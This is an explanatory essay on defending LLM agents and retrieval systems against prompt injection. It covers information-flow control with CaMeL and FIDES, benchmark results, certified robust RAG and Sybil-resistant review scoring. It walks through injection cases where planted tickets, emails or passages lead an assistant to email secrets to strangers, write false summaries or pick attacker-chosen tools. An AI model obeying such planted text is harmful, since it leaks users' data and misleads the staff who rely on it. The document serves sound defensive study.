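David C argued in December 2025 that it is dangerous to hope for a complete fix for prompt injection like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. Because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data, he sees a good chance that no such fix will ever exist. SQL injection has existed for nearly 30 years. By his account, it peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL databases without protecting them, and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add AI to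 most of their software on the assumption that prompt injection has a complete fix.

He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy. Tymshare could repair its compiler, however, whereas he considers a language model "inherently confusable". The lower attack success rates of models released in 2026 reduce the remaining risk but don't refute his argument, which is about how models process text. Developers can still make the code that executes tool calls check whose authority an action carries.

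David C therefore advises developers to limit the consequences of a successful injection, mainly through safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. He suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

For the retailer, this means imagining that the stranger controls Ruth's assistant. If the assistant has the memo in its context and a tool that can email anyone, the stranger could have the memo sent out, which is unacceptable. A narrower tool for answering tickets would limit the harm. Code would put only one customer's ticket and the public manual into the context, and fix that customer's address as the only recipient. A planted instruction could then send the stranger only their own ticket and the public manual. It could still produce a false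 promise of a refund, so a person might need to approve any reply that mentions money. Ruth's question about the recall would go to a separate assistant that cannot send anything.

David C also recommends detailed logs, including failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the assistant tries to email an address that isn't on the ticket, the code blocks the email and records the attempt. Harmless tickets should seldom cause such attempts, so an alert based on these attempts would probably waste far less staff time than a detector that checks the wording of every ticket.

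## Tracking where text came from and limiting what it can trigger

Under Biba's flexible rule, a single ticket lowers the integrity of Ruth's whole session. Information-flow control is more selective because code marks each piece of data with its source and secrecy, carries those marks through every computation, and checks them before the assistant acts. The assistant can then restrict what a stranger's ticket may trigger and still act on Ruth's own request.

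### Denning's lattice

The theory comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Most access control at the time checked whether a program could open a file but did not track where the information went afterwards. So a program that could read a secret file and write to a public one could copy the secret across.

Denning gave every object a security class and defined which classes may flow into which others. If a program computes a value from objects $a_1,\dots,a_n$, an operator $\oplus$ combines their classes, and the value may go into object $b$ only if

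$$\underline{a_1}\oplus\cdots\oplus\underline{a_n}\to\underline{b}$$

An underlined letter stands for the object's class, and the arrow means "may flow to". The classes form a lattice, so any two have a single least restrictive class that respects the limits of both. The operator $\oplus$ selects that class. In Denning's example, a value derived from medical and financial records may go only into an object cleared for both. If every step of a program is permitted, the whole sequence is too, so code can check one step at a time.

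Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this model to AI agents. Each piece of data has an integrity mark $i$ (1 for trusted, 0 for untrusted) and a set $R$ of people who may read it. Combined data takes the lower integrity and only the readers that both inputs share:

$$(i_1,R_1)\oplus(i_2,R_2)=(\min(i_1,i_2),\;R_1\cap R_2)$$

Suppose the recall memo's owner has listed two readers, Ruth and Omar, the head of purchasing. Omar doesn't work in support, so he may not read tickets. When the assistant compares the six tickets with the memo, the marks combine like this:

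| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall memo | Trusted | Ruth, Omar |
| Each ticket | Untrusted | Its customer, support staff |
| The comparison | Untrusted | Ruth |

The customers are excluded because each may read only their own ticket, and Ruth's colleagues in support because they aren't on the memo's list.

Before the assistant sends an email, code can check that every recipient is allowed to read the contents and that the decision to send came from trusted data. If a planted ticket leads the assistant to email the comparison to a stranger, the email fails both checks.

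The first check also fails if Ruth wants to send the comparison to Omar, because it would reveal what customers wrote in their tickets, which the retailer's permissions don't let him read. To allow the email, the retailer could let Omar read tickets, or Ruth could approve this one message. Security engineers call a deliberate relaxation of secrecy "declassification" and a deliberate decision to trust untrusted data "endorsement".

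Ruth can still read the comparison on her screen because Costa and colleagues don't treat a reply to the user as a consequential action. This is safe only if displaying the reply can't send anything out. EchoLeak got data out through a displayed reply.

### Why the marks spread through a language model

Conventional tracking tools follow values from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models because they may paraphrase or summarise a text, or use it only to choose the next tool. Nobody can reliably tell which words in the prompt influenced which part of the answer.

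Costa and colleagues therefore give each model response the combined marks of everything in the prompt. This is cautious, but once the assistant has read one ticket, every later tool call it proposes is marked untrusted.

Researchers have tried to make the marks more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced a response, generates a new response from those alone, and gives it only their marks. *Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs the influence of untrusted text after a run has finished, so it helps investigators but can't stop an email that has already been sent. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another system, Agent-Sentry, tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

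CaMeL and FIDES avoid most of the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that Willison traces to the "dual LLM" pattern he proposed in 2023 (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In that pattern, one model plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a second model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

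Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to summarise the week's kettle tickets and email the summary to Dana. The planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```python
tickets = search_tickets(product="kettle", days=7)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the faults reported", tickets)
send_email(to=staff_address("Dana"), body=summary)
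```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the tickets and stores them in a variable, with marks for their source and permitted readers. The planning model never receives them.
2. It passes the tickets to the reading model, which returns a summary. The summary gets the tickets' marks.
3. It checks the policy for sending email. Dana may read tickets, and her address came from the staff directory, so the email goes out.

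One of the tickets might contain an instruction to email the recall memo to a stranger. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The program contains no code to fetch the memo, and it sends email only to Dana.

Separating the two models is not enough. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

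CaMeL's marks deal with this case. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from untrusted notes, so the policy can block the email or ask the user to approve it. (CaMeL calls its marks "capabilities". They are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are references that grant access to a file.)

The design also improves privacy. The planning model never receives the retailer's data, so it can run on an outside company's servers while a smaller reading model runs on the retailer's own machines.

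### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also hides untrusted text from the planning model and checks the marks before each tool call. The main difference is that FIDES chooses one step at a time and can use trusted results from earlier steps, while CaMeL's planning model writes a program before the interpreter fetches anything.

FIDES hides data from the planning model only when that data would worsen the marks on the model's context. In a list of tickets, for example, the model might see the order numbers and dates, which the retailer's system recorded, but get a placeholder in place of each customer's text. The model can pass a placeholder to another tool or ask a quarantined model about the hidden text.

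Sometimes the next step depends on that text. Ruth might ask the assistant to book a call with the safety team if any ticket reports a burnt base. FIDES can require the quarantined model to answer only "true" or "false", and the planning model can read that answer. A planted ticket can make the answer wrong, but it can't deliver a new instruction through one bit. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so eight options carry at most three, while free text has no such limit. FIDES records the type of answer in the marks, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer from untrusted text and reject free text.

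On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026)). Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes for a coding assistant. In one scenario, a stranger writes a public post telling the assistant to copy information from private code into a public comment. The private code would be marked as readable only by certain people, so a check on the comment could block it.

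### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these studies use. It has 97 realistic tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging) and 629 security tests. Each test plants an injection in something the agent reads during a task. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. A later version adds injections to the office tasks, bringing the total to 949 tests.

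Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with marks and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, such as an attack marked successful although the policy had blocked the tool call.

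Adding marks to an ordinary agent stopped the attacks but also blocked most of the Slack tasks, because a single untrusted message in the context restricted later actions. FIDES recovered some of the lost task completions. It did worse than the marked agent only on travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools to run on untrusted text and GPT-4o often used the placeholders incorrectly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

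Independent researchers Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) have since rerun CaMeL. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, they compared it with their own agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks, with three runs per task. The table gives their results with GPT-5.2. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, so the totals differ.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
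| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, policy checks on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks reduced the number of tasks it completed from 32 to 18 of 48. With a second model, the number fell from 34 to 18. The samples are small, and the 95% range for 18 of 48 runs from about 11% to 64%.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across all four settings. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw is a rival system and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so the comparison may be unfavourable to CaMeL. But Garby and colleagues cite another group's finding that CaMeL completed a similar share of Slack tasks, 7 of 21, with policies on.

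Garby and colleagues also show how much of the protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 banking tests, the attack requires a tool call or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. For example, an instruction to send money fails when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. The marks and policies matter most in the other 47 tests, where the plan already includes the steps the attacker needs.

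A perfect score against AgentDojo's fixed attacks would be weak evidence that a text classifier works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted attacks automatically, using only whether each attempt succeeded. The detector PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let through 28% of the adapted ones. Of the five defences that had kept the fixed attacks' success rate near zero on that agent, only Progent, which limits what the agent's tools may do, remained effective against the adapted attacks. An adaptive attacker who rewords a ticket doesn't change the mark that records its source.

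### What the systems guarantee

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. Every sequence of tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the plan. If Ruth asks the assistant to refund any customer whose kettle has a burnt base, the plan includes a refund, and a customer can get one by lying about the base. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planning model had written a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose any tool. With the policy checks off, an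 attack succeeded.

As a second guarantee, CaMeL's interpreter checks the policy at every tool call. A suitable policy can stop the call even if planted text changes an address or an amount within a valid plan.

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if two sets of data differ only in their secrets, the same sequence of tool calls has the same visible effects on both. This prevents the assistant from copying the memo into a stranger's email, but people may still learn something about the memo from which tools the assistant called. For example, if the assistant books a safety call only when the memo mentions a fire risk, anyone who can view the calendar can tell whether the memo mentions one. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but judged that it would block too many useful tasks.

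Denning described this kind of leak in 1976. Consider the statement

```
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

If $b$ starts at 1, its final value reveals whether $a$ was 0, even when the program skips the assignment. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates the marks on $b$ only if the assignment runs, so a secret can end up in a variable marked public. They also found that CaMeL could treat untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries failed programs, so repeated retries could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

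These are faults in the tracking code, which developers can repair. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's features make information flow hard to analyse and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. Garby and colleagues built one and gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can't affect public results in any program written in it, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers any program the planning model writes in that language.

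Even a proved system depends on developers giving each source the right marks and putting a check on every sensitive tool. These systems also treat the user's request as trusted. CaMeL would have planned from the instruction in the SearchLeak attack, because it arrived as the employee's own request. The same could happen with instructions in a customer's email if Ruth pasted it into her question.

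### When one agent instructs another

Marks can also get lost between agents. Suppose the retailer has a coordinating agent that delegates work to a ticket agent and an email agent, and each runs CaMeL. The coordinating agent inserts the ticket agent's summary into a written instruction for the email agent. The email agent treats the whole instruction as a trusted request, so its planning model reads text that a customer influenced.

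Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with GPT-5.2. They also proved that if a system has at least two agents, some tool returns untrusted text, and the agents can carry out ordinary combinations of tool calls, then some user request will make untrusted text part of another agent's instructions.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. The first part holds the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any of it came from a tool's output. The second part holds data and its marks, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

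The evaluation covered five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each and no policies beyond the separation itself. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With CaMeL on each agent separately, 0.2% succeeded, all through messages between agents. No attacks succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

The average hides large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may be due more to weak attacks in the benchmark than to GPT-5.5's ability to resist stronger ones.

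These restrictions also hurt stronger models' performance less. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

### Source tags in the prompt

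A developer can also label the source in the prompt, for example by putting "untrusted customer text" before each ticket. The label resembles a provenance mark, but nothing enforces it, so the model may ignore it. This usually happened when Nasr and colleagues attacked Spotlighting, a defence that labels untrusted text in this way.

CaMeL and FIDES store the mark outside the text, and code compares it with the policy. If a customer's ticket claims to come from the head of support, its mark still identifies the source as a customer. The tag in the prompt can make the model follow fewer injections, so a developer may want both, but only the stored mark can support a guarantee.

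A system can lose this advantage if a text's content can change its marks. Costa and colleagues mention that a company might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. An attacker who got an injection past the detector would also get the document marked as trusted.

Some products check tool calls by their meaning. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's intent and rules in plain language. This could catch an unwanted action that the marks allow. But if a model makes the comparison, it can misjudge an action, so this check is another filter without a guarantee.

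### What a signature proves

Source marks are only as reliable as the evidence for where the text came from. A digital signature can provide that evidence. The sender's software computes it from the exact text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true or safe. A customer can sign a ticket that contains a false complaint or an injected instruction. Someone who steals an employee's key can also sign in that employee's name.

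Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses using DMARC, a standard that helps detect forged sender domains. This would stop a stranger from pretending to write from the retailer's own domain. An attacker could still send an EchoLeak email openly from an outside address, but the check would give the code a reliable reason to mark that email as untrusted.

A signature also stops matching once the text is rewritten. If a model summarises a signed ticket, the customer's signature doesn't match the summary, so the system itself still has to carry the source mark over from the ticket.

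### What the protection costs

The retailer has to write a policy for each tool that sets out who may receive the data and which arguments may come from untrusted text. For example, it might allow a customer's words in the body of an email but not in the recipient field. Staff have to update these policies whenever the retailer adds a tool or changes a job. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such policies.

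User approval allows exceptions, but people who have to approve many actions may stop reading the requests, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Microsoft argues that information-flow control can reduce approvals, because code can let an action proceed when its marks satisfy the policy. How many approvals this removes depends on the policy. If Ruth often sends ticket summaries to Omar and has to approve each one, she will soon click "yes" without reading the request.

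CaMeL plans in advance, so its planning model must write code to handle tickets it will never read. To do this, it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks. Plans also get longer when the agent can't predict its surroundings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

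The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text legitimately determines what to do next. Ruth might ask the assistant to read a supplier's email and do whatever it requests. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads, including more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES deliberately blocks many of these. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action, so the tasks such a system refuses are also the most dangerous to allow.

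Randori handles some of them through endorsement. Before the agent reads any real data, its planning model can declare that the plan will use a particular piece of untrusted text for a sensitive action. With one model, removing this ability lowered completed tasks from 36 to 30 of 48, but it also blocked the attack behind Randori's only two failures. In that attack, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Marks can't be used to distinguish a genuine bill from a false one when both come from the same untrusted file.

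In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise from this trade-off. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees. They recommend deliberately limiting agents so that untrusted text can't trigger any harmful action once an agent has taken it in.

Their designs include the dual LLM pattern and the map-reduce pattern, which Willison illustrates with a search through files. A separate model call reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant, and the system then combines the relevant files. For Ruth, each call could read one ticket and report whether it mentions a burnt base. A planted ticket could change only the answer for that ticket. But no call could detect that two customers had described the same fault in different words, and six tickets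 would need six calls.

A company can choose a different pattern for each task. The retailer could use map-reduce to count reported faults, use CaMeL or FIDES to write summaries, and have Ruth handle emails that ask for something unusual.

### Wrong summaries with correct marks

An attacker can still hijack the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for this model to return an empty summary. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the agent makes exactly the tool calls the user wanted, but the message it sends is empty.

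In Ruth's case, five tickets might report a burnt base while a sixth contains instructions that make the reading model write that customers found no safety faults. The interpreter would correctly mark the summary as untrusted and readable by support staff. The policy would still let the email go out, because Dana is allowed to receive it. Injected instructions could also change a label the reading model returns, such as whether a ticket is urgent, and the policy would not catch the error.

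Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the contents of a message to be trusted too. This would stop the false summary, but also every accurate summary of customers' tickets. The retailer could instead display the mark beside the summary, so Dana knows it rests on unverified text. She would still have to open the tickets to find out that the summary was wrong.

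## Limiting how far one author can sway a judgement about content

A planted ticket can make the summary wrong by leading the reading model to leave out five reports of a burnt base, even when every mark and permission is correct. Permissions can control who may review the kettle, but a model or a person has to judge from the text whether a review is favourable, relevant or well argued. Strangers wrote that text, but the retailer can still limit how much any one of them changes the result.

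### Judging each text alone

Isolation means that the system judges each text in a separate model call and ordinary code combines the results. The score for review $x_i$ is then

$$s_i=f(x_i)$$

If the system scores each review separately, as in pointwise ranking, a planted review can change only its own score. If it puts all the reviews into one prompt, the result is $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and any author can affect all of it. The ticket that hid the burnt bases could do so only because it was in the same prompt as the tickets that mentioned them, just as a planted document in a listwise ranking can change the rank of other documents.

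Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how often a model is fooled as more passages in a shared prompt contain altered claims. A small Llama 3.1 model checked facts against retrieved passages. It was almost never fooled when no passages were altered, but it was fooled 36% of the time with one altered passage, 54% with two and 72% with three. A larger model might do better.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes models that write a consensus statement from participants' opinions, one of which contains an injection. The researchers trained the models to list each participant's stance and work out the majority before writing. That should help, but the same model still counts the stances with the injection in its prompt. A separate call could classify each opinion and code could count the results, so that the injection could affect only one vote.

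### Averages and top places

Suppose the kettle has 200 reviews, five of them hostile, and a model scores each from 0 (unhappy) to 1 (happy) in isolation. If the honest reviews average $a$ and the hostile ones average $h$, the overall average is

$$\frac{195a+5h}{200}=a+\frac{5}{200}(h-a)$$

Both $a$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1, so the five reviews move the average by at most 0.025. In general, $m$ hostile texts among $n$ move it by at most $m/n$.

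This bound holds even if every hostile review hijacks the model completely. It requires only isolation and code that rejects any score outside the range, since a single accepted score of 1,000 would ruin the average. A product with few reviews gets much less protection. If the kettle had three honest reviews and five hostile ones, the limit would be 0.625. A small shift can also change a decision that depends on a cut-off. If the retailer investigates any product that averages below 0.40 and the honest average is 0.39, five hostile reviews are enough to prevent the investigation.

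Now suppose the model scores the same reviews for relevance to Dana's question, and the code passes only the three highest to the assistant. Five hostile reviews with perfect scores can fill all three places. Averaging gives each review a weight of 1/200, but this selection discards 197 of the 200, so an attacker only has to outscore the best few honest reviews.

Isolation therefore protects the scores but not the selection. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which presents two defences for the retrieval step, makes the same distinction. It explains that the known guarantees for majority voting apply when the votes produce one decision, whereas a retriever has to pick several documents. Returning only the top document would meet that condition but could make the answers much worse.

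### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended isolation from scores to answers. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage alone and then combines the answers. It was the first defence with a proof that a limited number of planted passages could not change some answers, whatever those passages contained.

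The proof is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the system takes a vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can plant one, which pushes out the passage in tenth place. Nine honest passages remain. If six of them support answer A and three support B, the planted passage can only make the vote 6–4. With $m$ planted passages, the answer is safe if

$$v_1-v_2>m$$

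where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the honest votes for the leading answer and the runner-up.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts a keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages. In the short-answer tests, if all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of the answers, so a single planted passage couldn't introduce a new keyword. A second version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads the passages separately. No probability can exceed 1, which limits the effect of each passage.

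Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the proof guarantees a correct answer. The table gives results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of which the attacker controls. The figures for biographies are quality scores out of 100 from another model. The last three rows use the keyword method.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
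| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Each question-answering test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The loss on biographies is larger, probably because keywords preserve a name or date better than they preserve a paragraph.

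A certified accuracy of 34% means that accuracy on those test questions can't fall below 34%, however an attack is worded. Attacks don't necessarily succeed on the other 66%, because some of those answers were wrong anyway and for others the proof was inconclusive. When Xiang and colleagues ran actual prompt injections on the first short-answer task, RobustRAG stayed at 64% accuracy, while ordinary RAG fell to 1%. RobustRAG's true accuracy against a determined attacker lies somewhere between the certified and measured figures. The certified figure is still valuable because, as Liu and colleagues found, few RAG defences have been tested against an attacker who makes repeated queries and adjusts to the answers.

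RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary RAG. It is also less accurate when no single passage contains the whole answer. Developers can reduce this problem by putting passages into small groups. In one test, groups of three restored seven points of lost accuracy. However, a planted passage then compromises its whole group, and certified accuracy falls.

### Later methods

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to avoid the loss of detail. Their system also answers from each document separately, but a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Code finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads those documents in full.

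When Mistral-7B wrote biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 73.5, RobustRAG scored 58.6, and the undefended system scored 72.9. With an injection in the lowest-ranked of ten documents, ReliabilityRAG scored 71.5 and the undefended system scored 11.5. On GPT-4o-mini with no attack, ReliabilityRAG lowered performance by no more than about one point on any of the three tasks in the main comparison.

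In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Under those assumptions, the chance of excluding every hostile document approaches certainty as the number of documents grows, but the theorem doesn't give the chance for a search that returns only ten. The documents are also isolated only until the last step, when the selected ones are put in the same prompt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover a document that behaves differently alongside others than it does alone.

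The two groups also disagree about search rank. Shen and colleagues trust it because web search engines have fought manipulation for decades, while Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can influence it. The retailer should ignore it too, since its ranking comes from text similarity, which an author can manipulate with little effort. A defence that trusts a manipulated ranking is much more likely to let a planted document through. In one ReliabilityRAG test with 50 documents, a planted document ended up in the final selection for 61% of questions when ranked first, compared with 0.8% when ranked last.

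Two methods from 2026 work with vectors. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form many small combinations of the retrieved texts and look for a tight cluster that contains more than half of them. With $K$ texts, $m$ of them hostile, and combinations of size $r$, most combinations are clean if

$$\binom{K-m}{r}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{r}$$

For eight texts in combinations of three, one hostile text leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers one hostile text in eight but not two. It limits how far the combined vector can turn but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. In one test the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is enough to allow a very different meaning. The measured attack success rate in that test was 1%, much better than the proof guarantees. Tan and colleagues designed the method to counter false claims,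 not injected instructions.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document shifts the internal state of a separate model and removes the outliers. Its proof assumes that malicious documents are a minority and that the shifts they cause differ clearly from those caused by benign documents. With one planted document in ten, the method cut attack success on Natural Questions from 38% to 3% for Llama 3.1. The model's ordinary accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 86% to 72% on another question set, where Mistral-7B's accuracy did not fall. With four or five planted documents, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Quan and colleagues advise combining the method with access control on the document collection.

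These methods suit questions with one right answer. Customers can honestly disagree about a kettle, and Shen and colleagues concede that their system would then favour the view expressed in the highest-ranked documents. A method that discards a hostile minority of reviews can also discard honest reviews from three customers whose kettles burned.

### Who counts as one author

Every bound so far assumes a limit on the number of hostile texts, but nothing in the texts enforces that limit. A seller who posts 100 fake reviews among 200 can move the average by up to 0.5.

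The retailer can instead limit each author. Code first averages the scores within each account and then averages across the $A$ accounts:

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A}\bar{s}_j$$

One account can now move the result by at most $1/A$, however many reviews it posts. For a selection, the code can allow each account one place. But a person with $b$ accounts can still move the average by $b/A$ and fill $b$ places. Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, a term that *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) traces to work by Douceur in 2002.

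Comparing the texts is a poor way to find such accounts. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, generated groups of six passages that supported the same false answer. A filter for shared words caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter based on embeddings caught 86% of the reworded groups while flagging 1.8% of legitimate pairs on the same topic. When set to catch 99%, it flagged 12% of the legitimate pairs. Rewording also made the attack more effective. When the model received the planted passages alongside genuine ones, it gave the false answer 23% of the time with reworded passages and 4% with copies.

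The difficulty goes beyond weak filters. If thirty customers report a burnt base in similar words, they may be thirty customers with the same fault or one person with thirty accounts. *GuardRAG* (2026), which removes suspicious clusters of similar passages, lists this as an unsolved problem, because genuine documents that agree closely can look coordinated. Bara proves a general version. Let $\Theta$ be the fact in question, $R$ the reports already received and $Z$ a new one. The new report adds no evidence when

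$$I(\Theta;Z\mid R)=0$$

which means that anyone who has $R$ learns nothing more about $\Theta$ from $Z$. No method that uses only the reports can tell in general whether they repeat one source or confirm it independently.

Bara also tested this with more than 20,000 model calls. When one source document became 32 reports and the software treated them as independent, its stated range of uncertainty contained the true value 26% of the time, down from 94% with one report. A tool for merging duplicates was highly sensitive to changes in wording but barely sensitive to a fourfold change in the number of real sources. Bara proposes authenticated provenance so that software can identify which reports share an origin.

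Here access control supports the judgement of content. The retailer's order records show who bought a kettle, and a reviewer can't change them by writing a review. If the average counts one review per purchase, 50 fake reviews of a $30 kettle require $1,500 of orders. A seller could return the kettles and get most of that back. The retailer can't ignore all reviews from people who returned their kettles, because Dana wants to know why they did. It could limit how many returned orders count for each payment card or delivery address. A seller could still pay real customers to lie, but would need another person for each extra review.

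The limit also has to cover anything the system derives from a document. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that excluded passages from any document missing from a register of approved files. The filter was the most effective layer and used no assessment of content, but some attacks still succeeded through descriptions that the software had extracted from the excluded documents during indexing. The register also provided no way to tell a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment. If the retailer stores model-written summaries of reviews, each summary needs the account records of the reviews it summarises.

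### Random checks by people

Staff can check the model's labels by reading a sample of the reviews. Code should draw the sample at random, because a sample of only low-confidence labels would miss any hijacked label with high confidence. Staff also need to see the text that the model received, including anything invisible on the page.

A small sample is bad at finding a few hostile reviews. If staff read 20 of the 200 reviews, the chance that they come across at least one of the five hostile ones is

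$$1-\binom{180}{5}\Big/\binom{200}{5}\approx 41\%$$

Reading 20 reviews at two minutes each takes 40 minutes. Raising the chance of finding at least one of the five reviews that hijacked the model to 95% would mean reading about 90, which takes three hours. But five reviews can hardly move the average. Sixty such reviews could move it by up to 0.3, and the chance that a sample of 20 missed all of them would be below 0.1%. Sampling is therefore most likely to find a hijacking review when there are many of them, which is also when the bound gives the least protection.

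Staff can also estimate the share of unhappy customers without the model. If they label 100 randomly chosen reviews from a large collection, which takes three hours and twenty minutes, their estimate is accurate to about ten percentage points either way. Halving the error takes four times as long. Neither kind of check detects a well-written false complaint, because a person who reads it will label it negative, just as the model did. To detect it, staff would have to compare the complaint with the order and, if possible, the returned kettle.

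Rare safety reports need different treatment, since an average would hide them and a sample would probably miss them. The retailer could have a model check each review separately for mentions of burning, and have a person read every flagged review from a verified buyer. An attacker could waste staff time with false reports, but the limits per buyer would restrict how many. The model might still overlook an honest report, but someone else's review could not cause that error.
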